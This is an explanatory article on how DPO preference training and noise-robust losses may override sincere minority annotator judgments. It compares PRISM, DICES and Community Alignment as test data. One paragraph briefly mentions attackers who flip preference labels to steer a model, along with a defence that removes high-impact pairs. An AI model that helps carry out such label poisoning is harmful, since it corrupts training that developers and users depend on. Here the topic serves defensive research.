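# Using preference datasets that keep annotator disagreement to test whether robust training losses suppress minority views

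## How preference training loses sight of who disagreed

Companies that build chat assistants train the underlying language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers that people wrote. In the next stage, preference training, people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and further training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the ones they chose. The people who compare or rate responses are called annotators. They often disagree, sometimes because one of them clicked the wrong button and sometimes because they hold different views. Researchers have designed robust preference losses, which are training objectives that limit the influence of wrong labels. Such a loss could also limit the influence of annotators who sincerely hold an uncommon view, because most training data records a mistake and a minority opinion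 in the same way.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of when Malaysia became independent as an illustration. The answer is 1957 if the question is about the Federation of Malaya, which became independent that year, and 1963 if it is about Malaysia, which Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed that year. Suppose 100 annotators compare a response that gives 1957 with one that gives 1963, and that 80 of them, mostly from the peninsula, choose 1957 while 20, mostly from Sabah and Sarawak, choose 1963. The 20 are a minority in the sense that their judgment on this question is less common in the data, whatever their share of the country's population.

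### From a choice to a margin

Each annotator's choice yields a preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which was preferred. To learn from such pairs, a trainer needs some rule that links the quality of responses to the choices people make. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x, y)$, a single number for how good the response is, and makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

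$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

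In the older form of preference training, developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate model. Their method, DPO, reads a reward off the language model itself:

$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

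Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the same model from before preference training. The logarithm is natural, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely.

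The margin is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair. Write $y_w$ for the response that the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the one that the annotator rejected. The DPO loss for the pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)$$

and the trainer adjusts $\theta$ to make the average of this loss over the dataset as small as possible. A large positive margin makes the loss nearly zero. A negative margin means that the model ranks the pair against the label, and the update is strongest there.

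Now put in the 100 labels about Malaysia, with $m$ as the margin of 1957 over 1963. For the twenty annotators who chose 1963 the winner and the loser trade places, which flips the sign of the margin, so the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -0.8 \log \sigma(m) - 0.2 \log \sigma(-m)$$

The loss has slope $\sigma(m) - 0.8$, so it is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 0.8$, at a margin of $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4$, or about 1.39. If only five annotators had chosen 1963, the margin would have been about 2.94. The twenty who did choose it therefore lower the margin, but training retains nothing else about them.

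The 0.80 describes the annotators' choices, and it doesn't mean that the trained model will answer "1963" one time in five. Rearranging the definition of the margin shows that training multiplies the model's odds of saying 1957 over 1963 by $e^{m/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ that factor is 4. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) uses $\beta = 0.5$ in its experiments, which makes the factor 16, so a model that started out evenly split between the two responses would choose 1963 about 6% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about a million. Ordinary DPO can therefore fit the annotators' 80/20 split perfectly and still produce a model that almost never gives the answer a fifth of them preferred.

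Very different groups of annotators would produce the same margin of 1.39. In one group of 100, eighty might firmly hold to 1957 and twenty to 1963. In another, all 100 might favour 1957 but each have a one-in-five chance of clicking the wrong response. The loss contains the prompt, the responses and the label, but nothing about the annotator, so training on it cannot separate the two cases. Liu and colleagues illustrate preference data with two answers to the question of who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator preferred the second answer. If twenty annotators in a hundred had chosen Zuma, the obvious explanation would be carelessness or out-of-date knowledge, but DPO would still fit a margin of 1.39.

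Standard preference training assumes that one reward function fits everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) instead gives each type of user their own reward function. The share of people who prefer A is then an average of sigmoids, one for each type, and a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general reproduce this average. Anonymous labels are also not enough to recover the average reward across types. The paper shows that DPO ranks responses by the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. That chance reflects how many people prefer a response much more than how strongly they prefer it. In one of the paper's examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium. Long and short tie for the highest average reward,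 but DPO ranks medium first.

### Merging the labels, or not

Before training, someone has to decide how to give the 100 labels to the algorithm. Majority voting keeps one pair, labelled 1957, and discards the count. Nothing in the data then opposes the majority, so the ideal margin is infinite and the actual margin grows until training stops. Averaging also keeps one pair but labels it 0.80. Keeping every label produces 100 training items, 80 favouring 1957 and 20 favouring the other answer. For DPO, averaging the choices and keeping them all are equivalent because both give the same weighted sum as the loss. Averaging ratings can lose more information, since a response that four people rate 3, 3, 3 and 3 has the same mean as one that they rate 5, 5, 1 and 1.

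The way ratings are merged measurably affects the trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on responses to gender-related prompts, then used DPO to train models on differently merged versions of the toxicity ratings. Pooled over seven models, toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, by 0.229 when they averaged the ratings, and by 0.158 when they used majority vote. It fell by just 0.039 when they kept only the responses on which all raters agreed, which may be partly due to a shortage of data, since raters differed on about 85% of the responses. But a shortage of data can't explain why averaging beat majority voting, because both leave at most one rating per response. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity, so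 the experiment shows that merging discards useful information but doesn't measure whether the trained models fit the minority's judgments any better.

Keeping every label may also do little to preserve minority views. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets that had previously released only merged labels: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The team then trained Bradley–Terry reward models and tested whether a small reward difference on new pairs predicted disagreement among annotators. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where guessing scores 0.5, and training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label made little difference. In theory, the minority's only trace is a smaller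 reward difference on disputed pairs, but this did not appear outside the training data. The study tested separate reward models, not DPO-trained ones, but both use the same likelihood, and there is no obvious reason for DPO to do better. A reward model that predicted a spread as well as a mean reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which suggests that the text of a pair gives a weak clue to whether people will disagree about it.

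Some information is lost even earlier, when the annotator has to pick a winner. An annotator who chooses 1957 may also find 1963 acceptable. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge separately whether each of three responses was acceptable, with three participants per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts, two or more responses were each approved by at least two of the three participants. The sample is small and the threshold for approval is low, but the result supports their point that merging by itself "cannot distinguish an invalid non-winner from a valid non-winner". *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) similarly argues that two-way comparisons oversimplify people's views even when a dataset keeps each annotator's label.

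### Why developers want losses that resist wrong labels

It is still reasonable to distrust labels, because many are noisy. Label noise, in the strict sense, consists of labels that do not express the annotator's own considered judgment, such as slips and random clicks. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated the same comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They picked the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The remainder are not all reversals, because switching to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat. Dismissing bad annotators would not solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistent each annotator was in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, and found a continuous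 spread with no separate cluster of unreliable people.

Noisy labels also harm preference training. Gao and colleagues deliberately corrupted preference labels and tracked how often the trained model's responses beat those of the model before training. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points; above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Some corruption may be malicious. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend against an attacker who flips labels to steer the model towards a chosen behaviour. They remove or downweight the pairs with the most impact on training.

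Robust losses help against the noise that researchers inject. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), with 40% of labels flipped and GPT-5 as the judge, a model trained with ordinary DPO beat its starting point in 62.0% of comparisons, and one trained with a robust loss did so in 71.0%. The gap was smaller when people judged responses to a sample of 100 prompts, at 62.6% against 67.6%.

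The difficulty is how these papers define a wrong label. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every pair has a true preference and that chance flips it with the same probability for every annotator and prompt. Gao and colleagues call a label noisy if it contradicts a ground truth such as an expert's preference, so if the expert says 1957, all twenty votes for 1963 are noise. Using this definition, they put noise at 20 to 40% of the pairs in common use. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes further and lists human subjectivity as a source of noise, along with inconsistent behaviour and errors by automated judges. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) treats a dataset as a mixture of correct and incorrect pairs and defines cleaning as removing or correcting the incorrect ones, which doesn't allow for pairs on which annotators sincerely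 disagree.

Estimates of the amount of noise vary accordingly. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites about 25 to 30% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 6.09% for UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled, and 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF. The figures don't contradict one another because they describe different datasets, but none of them measures what share of the supposed errors the annotators would stand by.

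Statistical models that do allow for differences between annotators can have the same problem. One common approach, which Liu and colleagues describe, gives each annotator a reliability score that multiplies the reward difference, but still uses a single reward for everyone. Such a model would treat someone from Sabah who consistently answers from the 1963 point of view as an unreliable judge of the majority's reward, and might even give them a negative score after enough such answers.

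The standard test of a robust loss cannot show whether it suppresses minority views. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses this test, randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 5 to 30% of the pairs in an existing dataset and measuring how well training holds up. Random swaps are spread evenly across prompts and aren't tied to particular annotators, whereas the votes for 1963 were already in the data, are concentrated on particular questions and come from particular people. A loss could pass this test by recovering the swapped labels while also overriding the twenty annotators.

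To tell a mistaken label from a sincere minority judgment, a robust preference loss would need some usable difference between the two. To test whether it can, a researcher would need to know which labels were which. Merged labels cannot provide that knowledge. A dataset that preserves disagreement might, because it keeps each annotator's own judgment, linked to an identifier and usually to a profile. The best-known examples are PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Shirali and colleagues show that even knowing only that the same person labelled two pairs is enough for a first-order correction to DPO's objective.

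## What PRISM, DICES and similar datasets record

An ideal dataset for testing whether a robust loss overrides minority views would contain preference pairs, because DPO trains on pairs. Many people would judge each pair, so that researchers could see which judgment was uncommon. Each person would also judge some pairs twice, which would help distinguish that person's views from accidental clicks. PRISM, DICES and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, each have only some of these features, because their designers had other purposes.

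### Many judgments from each person

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) wanted to link people's backgrounds to what they like in a chatbot's responses. They recruited 1,500 English speakers in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. The task took 70 minutes on average.

Participants first filled in a profile covering age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, level of English, and countries of birth and residence, and they could decline to answer. The 75 countries usually cited for PRISM are countries of birth. Participants also described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave, and marked on sliders how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity.

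PRISM then asked each participant to have six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something connected to their values, and two about something that people in their community would disagree on. The participant wrote an opening prompt, and up to four models from a pool of 21 answered it. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, and at each later turn the participant scored two alternative responses from that model.

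This produced 68,371 scored responses in 8,011 conversations, or about 46 scores per person. Scores hold more information than choices. Someone who scores two responses 90 and 20 has a much stronger preference than someone who scores them 61 and 60, but a label that records only the preferred response would be the same in both cases. But scoring is harder than choosing, which adds noise, and one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's. Later turns are also less informative than opening turns, because both responses come from one model and tend to be similar and get similar scores.

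The main drawback of PRISM for testing robust losses is that participants wrote their own prompts, so each set of responses normally has a single judge. If a participant prefers the response that declines to take a side on abortion, nobody else has scored the same set of responses, so the data can't show whether she is in the minority. Kirk and colleagues did find clusters of nearly identical prompts. One cluster, about whether God exists, includes seven religious and seven non-religious participants. A researcher could compare the kinds of response these fourteen people liked, but they weren't choosing between the same texts.

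Because participants chose their own prompts, differences between groups of people can also reflect differences in topic. For example, older participants talked about elections and travel more than younger ones did. If a trained model fits older people's judgments badly, the reason could be that their views are uncommon or that responses about travel are hard to tell apart.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and linked their new answers to their old profiles. Participants wrote new prompts and talked to four new models, two of which the team had trained on PRISM. The team did not ask them to repeat their old judgments. After the conversations, each participant ranked the four models and rated each one on a slider, so a researcher can check whether the two answers match. Participants gave both answers in one sitting, so a match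 might reflect memory as much as a stable view.

### Many people judging each reply

DICES, short for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety, has far fewer conversations but far more raters for each. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) took the conversations from a collection of about 8,000 in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. Raters read a conversation of up to five turns and judged only the chatbot's last reply.

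DICES raters judged each reply by answering questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a product. One part of DICES has 16 of these questions and the other has 24, each answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". The researchers then combined each rater's answers into an overall label for the reply. The label was unsafe if any answer was "Yes", unsure if there was no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure", and safe if every answer was "No".

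Under this rule, two DICES raters who both count as finding a reply unsafe may have objected to different things. The rule also magnifies the effect of mistaken "Yes" answers. If a rater had a 1% chance of clicking "Yes" by mistake on each of the 16 questions, independently each time, about 15% of the replies they considered safe would be labelled unsafe, because $1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$. Mistakes in the other direction would matter less whenever a rater had answered "Yes" to several questions. So even accidental errors in DICES's overall labels are unlikely to be symmetric, although the simplest robust losses assume that they are.

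DICES-350 has 350 conversations, and 123 raters in the United States judged every one. The researchers later removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 raters and 36,400 overall ratings, which is why some descriptions of the data give 123 raters and others give 104. DICES-990 has 990 conversations and 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States. The researchers removed 13 of these raters. Each rater saw only some of the conversations, about 417 on average before filtering, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

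The filter does by hand something similar to what a robust loss does automatically. The researchers removed people who worked suspiciously fast and people who gave every conversation the same label. Speed is reasonable evidence of carelessness, but giving the same label every time is weaker evidence, since someone with a very permissive idea of safety could honestly call all 350 replies safe. Judging from the published counts, the filter removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. These numbers are small, and the men may really have been more careless. But a researcher testing whether training suppresses uncommon judgments should run the analysis with and without the removed raters, since the filter may have suppressed some of those judgments before training began.

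Every conversation in DICES-350 also has a safety label that an expert assigned and five other experts checked. This label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. If the expert's label counts as the truth, as in Gao and colleagues' definition of noise, the majority was wrong on about a third of the conversations. Aroyo and colleagues, however, acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

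### When the responses on offer are too alike

A dataset can keep every annotator's label and still miss a disagreement if the candidate responses don't differ on the point in dispute. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the two groups' labels may look the same.

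Developers usually sample several candidate responses independently. If a model draws on faith in 4% of its replies to such prompts, the chance that at least one of four candidates does so is $1 - 0.96^4$, or about 15%. For the other 85% of prompts, an annotator who wants a religious reply has no way to show it.

Real models are about this uniform. The team tested 21 of them on everyday prompts, using two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. On average across the models, at least one of four responses leaned traditional for 15% of prompts, and at least one leaned towards survival values for 30%. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, did not reliably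 widen the range of values.

The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which makes a response less likely if the set already contains a similar one, rather than drawing each response independently. They did this with a simple instruction, telling a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%.

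They also checked whether this matters for training, using the prompts from PRISM. GPT-4o picked the response that best matched a chosen set of values, such as traditional values, and the researchers trained models on those picks. All the labels therefore favoured the same values, with no opposing majority. Even so, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters hardly learned the preference from PRISM's original responses. After DPO, its answers were more traditional than the untrained version's in 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. When the model was trained on negatively correlated responses to the same prompts, the figure was 81%. For survival values, the figures were 62% and 81%.

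This makes it harder to test a robust loss on PRISM. If ordinary DPO barely learns a minority's preference, a robust loss has little left to suppress, so finding no added suppression would not be reassuring. The experiment doesn't show that PRISM is useless for such tests, because it covers two scales of values and only the opening turns, and GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results. Kirk and colleagues also found that length, formatting and refusals affected participants' scores, so PRISM's responses do vary in some ways that people care about. A sensible precaution is to check that ordinary DPO can learn the minority's preference before testing whether a robust loss removes it.

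Zhang, Milli and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who worked in two waves during 2025. In each comparison, the annotator chose one of four responses, so their ranking of the other three is unknown. Annotators started with prompts that the researchers supplied and later wrote their own. Llama-3.3-70B answered the opening prompt of each conversation with three negatively correlated responses and one ordinary response. The annotator wrote every later prompt, and the model answered each with four negatively correlated responses.

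Two features make the dataset especially useful for studying suppression. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing, so those choices probably weren't accidental clicks. And for each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose from the same set of responses, which gives at least 25,820 comparisons, or 11% of the dataset.

Unfortunately, those shared prompts cover mild subjects like travel, writing and career advice. The researchers used a language model to write them and told it to avoid politics, health, hate speech, misinformation and human rights, among other subjects. Contentious subjects come up mainly in the prompts that annotators wrote themselves, where only one person judged the responses. The sampling method also affects how much annotators disagree, because it shows them responses that an ordinary chatbot would rarely produce. The rate of disagreement in Community Alignment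 is therefore not an estimate of how often users would disagree about a real chatbot's answers.

Its quality checks were less likely than those of DICES to remove people for their opinions. In each attention test, only one response was relevant. For example, a request for a school science essay might come with one essay and replies about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. No plausible minority view would lead an annotator to prefer the irrelevant replies. The researchers removed annotators who failed two or more of these tests during the training phase. They also removed people whose explanations were repeatedly poor, which is more of a judgment call and could count against annotators who write less fluently in English.

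### Datasets about culture

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese on subjects such as social norms, proverbs and everyday habits. Native speakers ranked the responses to each question and rated them from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. Most of the responses came from nine language models. The dataset has about 31,700 rated responses, but its main annotators were only two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers.

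Nine more people rated a sample of CARE's responses a second time, and they agreed closely with the main annotators. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This doesn't show that people within these cultures rarely disagree, because the task was to judge what suits the culture, and two people can agree about what their neighbours expect while wanting different things themselves. Annotators for Community Alignment, by contrast, were told to rely only on their own opinions. CARE is a good source of culturally specific views, but it treats each culture as having one view, so it cannot reveal a minority within a culture.

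D3CODE (2024) is closer to DICES. More than 4,000 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of short English texts and answered a questionnaire about their moral values. D3CODE covers many more countries than DICES, but it contains ratings of single texts and no preference pairs.

### What each dataset makes it possible to see

The table compares the three datasets that suit tests of robust losses best, with the two parts of DICES in separate columns.

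| | PRISM | DICES-350 | DICES-990 | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator identifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Profile fields | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, level of English, countries of birth and residence; stated values and preferences about AI | Age group, gender, race or ethnicity | Country, gender, race or ethnicity; age group for 117 of 173 raters | Country, age group, gender, ethnicity, education, political orientation |
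| People judging the same item | 1 | 123 (104 after filtering) | 60–70 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts; 1 on annotators' own prompts |
| Repeat judgments by one person | Not part of the design | Not part of the design | Not part of the design | Not part of the design |
| Option to abstain | No, but equal scores are possible | "Unsure" on each safety question | "Unsure" on each safety question | No, except for technical faults |
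| Pairs or single ratings | A 1–100 score for each of up to four responses | Safety answers about one reply | Safety answers about one reply | A choice of one response from four |
| Languages | English | English | English | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi |

PRISM and DICES have opposite strengths. A researcher can turn PRISM's scores into preference pairs for training, and can follow each participant's judgments across a median of 19 sets of responses. But PRISM doesn't show whether a given preference was a minority one, because nobody else judged the same responses. The researcher would have to infer this from similar prompts or from the participant's profile, and either inference could be wrong.

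All 104 raters in DICES-350 judged every conversation, and the dataset links each rating to its rater. If 20 raters call a reply unsafe, researchers can identify all 20 and check whether the same people object to similar replies in other conversations, which would be unlikely if they were clicking at random. But the raters did not compare pairs of replies, so DPO cannot use their ratings until someone constructs pairs from them, which requires further assumptions.

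Community Alignment has both pairs and shared items, but ten people per item is not many. If 20% of the population hold a view, a random group of ten will include nobody who holds it about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$). The standard error of the estimated share, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / n}$, or about 13 percentage points for ten annotators and 4 for 104. An 8–2 split could plausibly come from a population where only 5% hold the minority view, or from one that is evenly divided. Conclusions about single prompts in Community Alignment are therefore unreliable, and a test of suppression would have to pool many prompts.

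No annotator in these datasets answered the same question twice. DICES-350, for example, has 43,050 rows before filtering, which is 350 conversations times 123 raters, or one row per rater per conversation. An identifier shows who gave a label, but without repeated ratings we can't tell whether that person would give it again.

### Who took part

The identifiers and profiles are useful only for the people the researchers recruited. PRISM includes samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, chosen to match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues partly corrected the imbalance that remained, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues count 473 people in the balanced samples. For the rest of the world, the PRISM team ran 33 separate country studies and balanced them by gender where they could. These studies have about 900 participants in total, or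 roughly 27 per country. If a fifth of a country holds a view, about five of its participants would hold it, each writing about different things.

Language requirements narrow the range of participants further. PRISM recruited only English speakers, and its sample is disproportionately White, Western and educated. Community Alignment has prompts and responses in five languages, but even annotators who judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese needed some English to read the instructions and write their explanations. Among its American annotators, 42% had at least some graduate education and only 8% had no education beyond secondary school. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that the team helped them by video call. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country, but couldn't balance it by education.

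The profile categories are also broad. Community Alignment divides annotators in France into immigrants and non-immigrants, those in Italy into Italians and foreign nationals, and those in India into Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and other. The DICES-350 team planned to recruit about ten people for each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, and said these simplified groupings made recruitment manageable. If a religious or regional community shares a view but the profile has no field for that community, its members' labels will look like unrelated individual disagreements, which are easy to mistake for noise. PRISM's fields are the most detailed, but they would still record an annotator from Sabah and one from the Malay peninsula as born and living in Malaysia, and only their ethnicity or religion might distinguish the two regions.

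## How judgments of helpfulness and harm differ between groups

In one DICES-350 conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, against 36% of the 25 White raters. They suggest that generations of violence against Black Americans explain the gap. The raters who did not call the reply unsafe were in the minority, but they came disproportionately from the largest ethnic group in the pool.

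A gap between groups on one conversation could arise simply because the White raters in this pool were more lenient about everything, or because the 25 happened to include a few unusually lenient people. A systematic group difference is a gap that remains after allowing for the item and the individual annotator.

### Separating the group from the item and the person

The usual tool for estimating such differences is mixed-effects regression, also called multilevel modelling. It treats each rating as a sum of separate contributions. If annotator $i$ belongs to group $g$ and judges item $j$, then

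$$z_{ij} = \alpha + \beta_g + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is how harmful the item seems to the annotator, who answers "unsafe" if $z_{ij}$ is above a threshold. The baseline is $\alpha$, and $\beta_g$ is the group's average departure from it. $u_i$ is how strict this person is compared with others in the group, $v_j$ is how harmful people in general find the item, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else, including slips. The model is "mixed" because it estimates each $\beta_g$ as a fixed number but treats the $u_i$ and $v_j$ as random draws from a bell curve, which pulls the estimates for people and items with few ratings toward the average.

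Leaving out $u_i$ would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Of the 104 raters in DICES-350, 25 are White and 23 are Black, and these two groups gave 16,800 overall ratings. If those ratings were independent, the standard error of the gap between the two groups' rates of "unsafe" would be about 0.7 percentage points. But if individual raters' rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is at least $20\sqrt{1/25 + 1/23}$, or about 5.8 points, no matter how many conversations each person judges.

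The equation also shows why some group differences in ratings don't matter for preference training. If the same annotator compares responses A and B, subtracting one rating from the other gives

$$z_{iA} - z_{iB} = (v_A - v_B) + (\varepsilon_{iA} - \varepsilon_{iB})$$

Both $\beta_g$ and $u_i$ cancel. A group that finds everything slightly less harmful will still prefer the same response in each pair, although on a coarse scale its members may rate more pairs as ties. For two groups to prefer different responses, they must react differently to particular items, which requires another term, $\gamma_{gj}$, for group $g$'s specific reaction to item $j$. The gap on the lynching conversation may be an example. A study that reports only average gaps therefore gives little evidence of whether the groups would disagree over preference pairs.

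### Agreement within a group and across groups

Item-specific differences do show up in patterns of agreement. The most common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is how much pairs of annotators disagree about the same item, and $D_e$ is how much they would disagree if their labels were unrelated to the items. If annotators label a third of replies unsafe and the rest safe, two unrelated labels would differ $2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3}$, or 44%, of the time. If the annotators differ 35% of the time, alpha is $1 - 0.35/0.44$, or about 0.21. When one label is very common, alpha can be low even though annotators nearly always agree. For example, if 95% of labels are "safe", unrelated labels would differ only 9.5% of the time, so annotators who differ 8% of the time have an alpha of 0.16.

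In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measure how distinctive a group's view is by dividing agreement within the group by agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The measure uses both kinds of agreement because agreement within a group may be high only because the items are easy for everyone, while agreement across groups may be low because the task is so hard that nobody agrees. To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, keep the ratings fixed, and recalculate the ratio many times. They then correct for having tested many groups, since some would look distinctive by luck.

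They applied this method to DICES-350 and to D3, the offensiveness ratings from D3CODE. For D3, 4,309 people from eight world regions judged 4,554 social media comments. The table gives some of the results.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Ratio | Significance of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DICES-350* | | | | | |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | Survives correction |
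| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | Only before correction |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 | Only before correction |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | Only before correction |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | Only before correction |
| *D3* | | | | | |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 530 | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 | Survives correction |
| North America | 551 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 | Survives correction |
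| Western Europe | 552 | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 | Survives correction |
| Indian cultural sphere | 554 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 | Not significant |
| Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) | 540 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 | Not significant |

The nine white men in DICES-350 are the only group whose ratio remains significant after the correction. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the group's cohesion to a strong preference for "safe". These men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one in the whole pool. If this preference fully explains their cohesion, much of their difference from the pool is general leniency, which would cancel out in a comparison between two responses.

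A ratio well below 1, like that of Asian women, suggests that the category combines people with different views. Homan and colleagues' analysis of a larger set of DICES ratings, which distinguished South Asian from East Asian raters, supports this explanation. They found that South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call replies unsafe, while East Asian women were less likely. Combining the two groups as "Asian" could hide both differences.

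Which group appears most cohesive also depends on the statistic. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters were the most cohesive ethnic group in DICES-350 by Krippendorff's alpha, but White raters scored highest on the share of a group that gave its most popular answer. A group that mostly answers "safe" will score high on this second measure, whereas alpha discounts agreement that comes from everyone favouring the same label.

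### Ethnicity, gender, age and country in DICES

Homan and colleagues fitted Bayesian mixed-effects models to 101,286 overall ratings from 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone. They estimated an 89% probability that men and women differed, but only a 38% probability that the difference was large. Differences appeared when they considered ethnicity and gender together. For example, they estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe.

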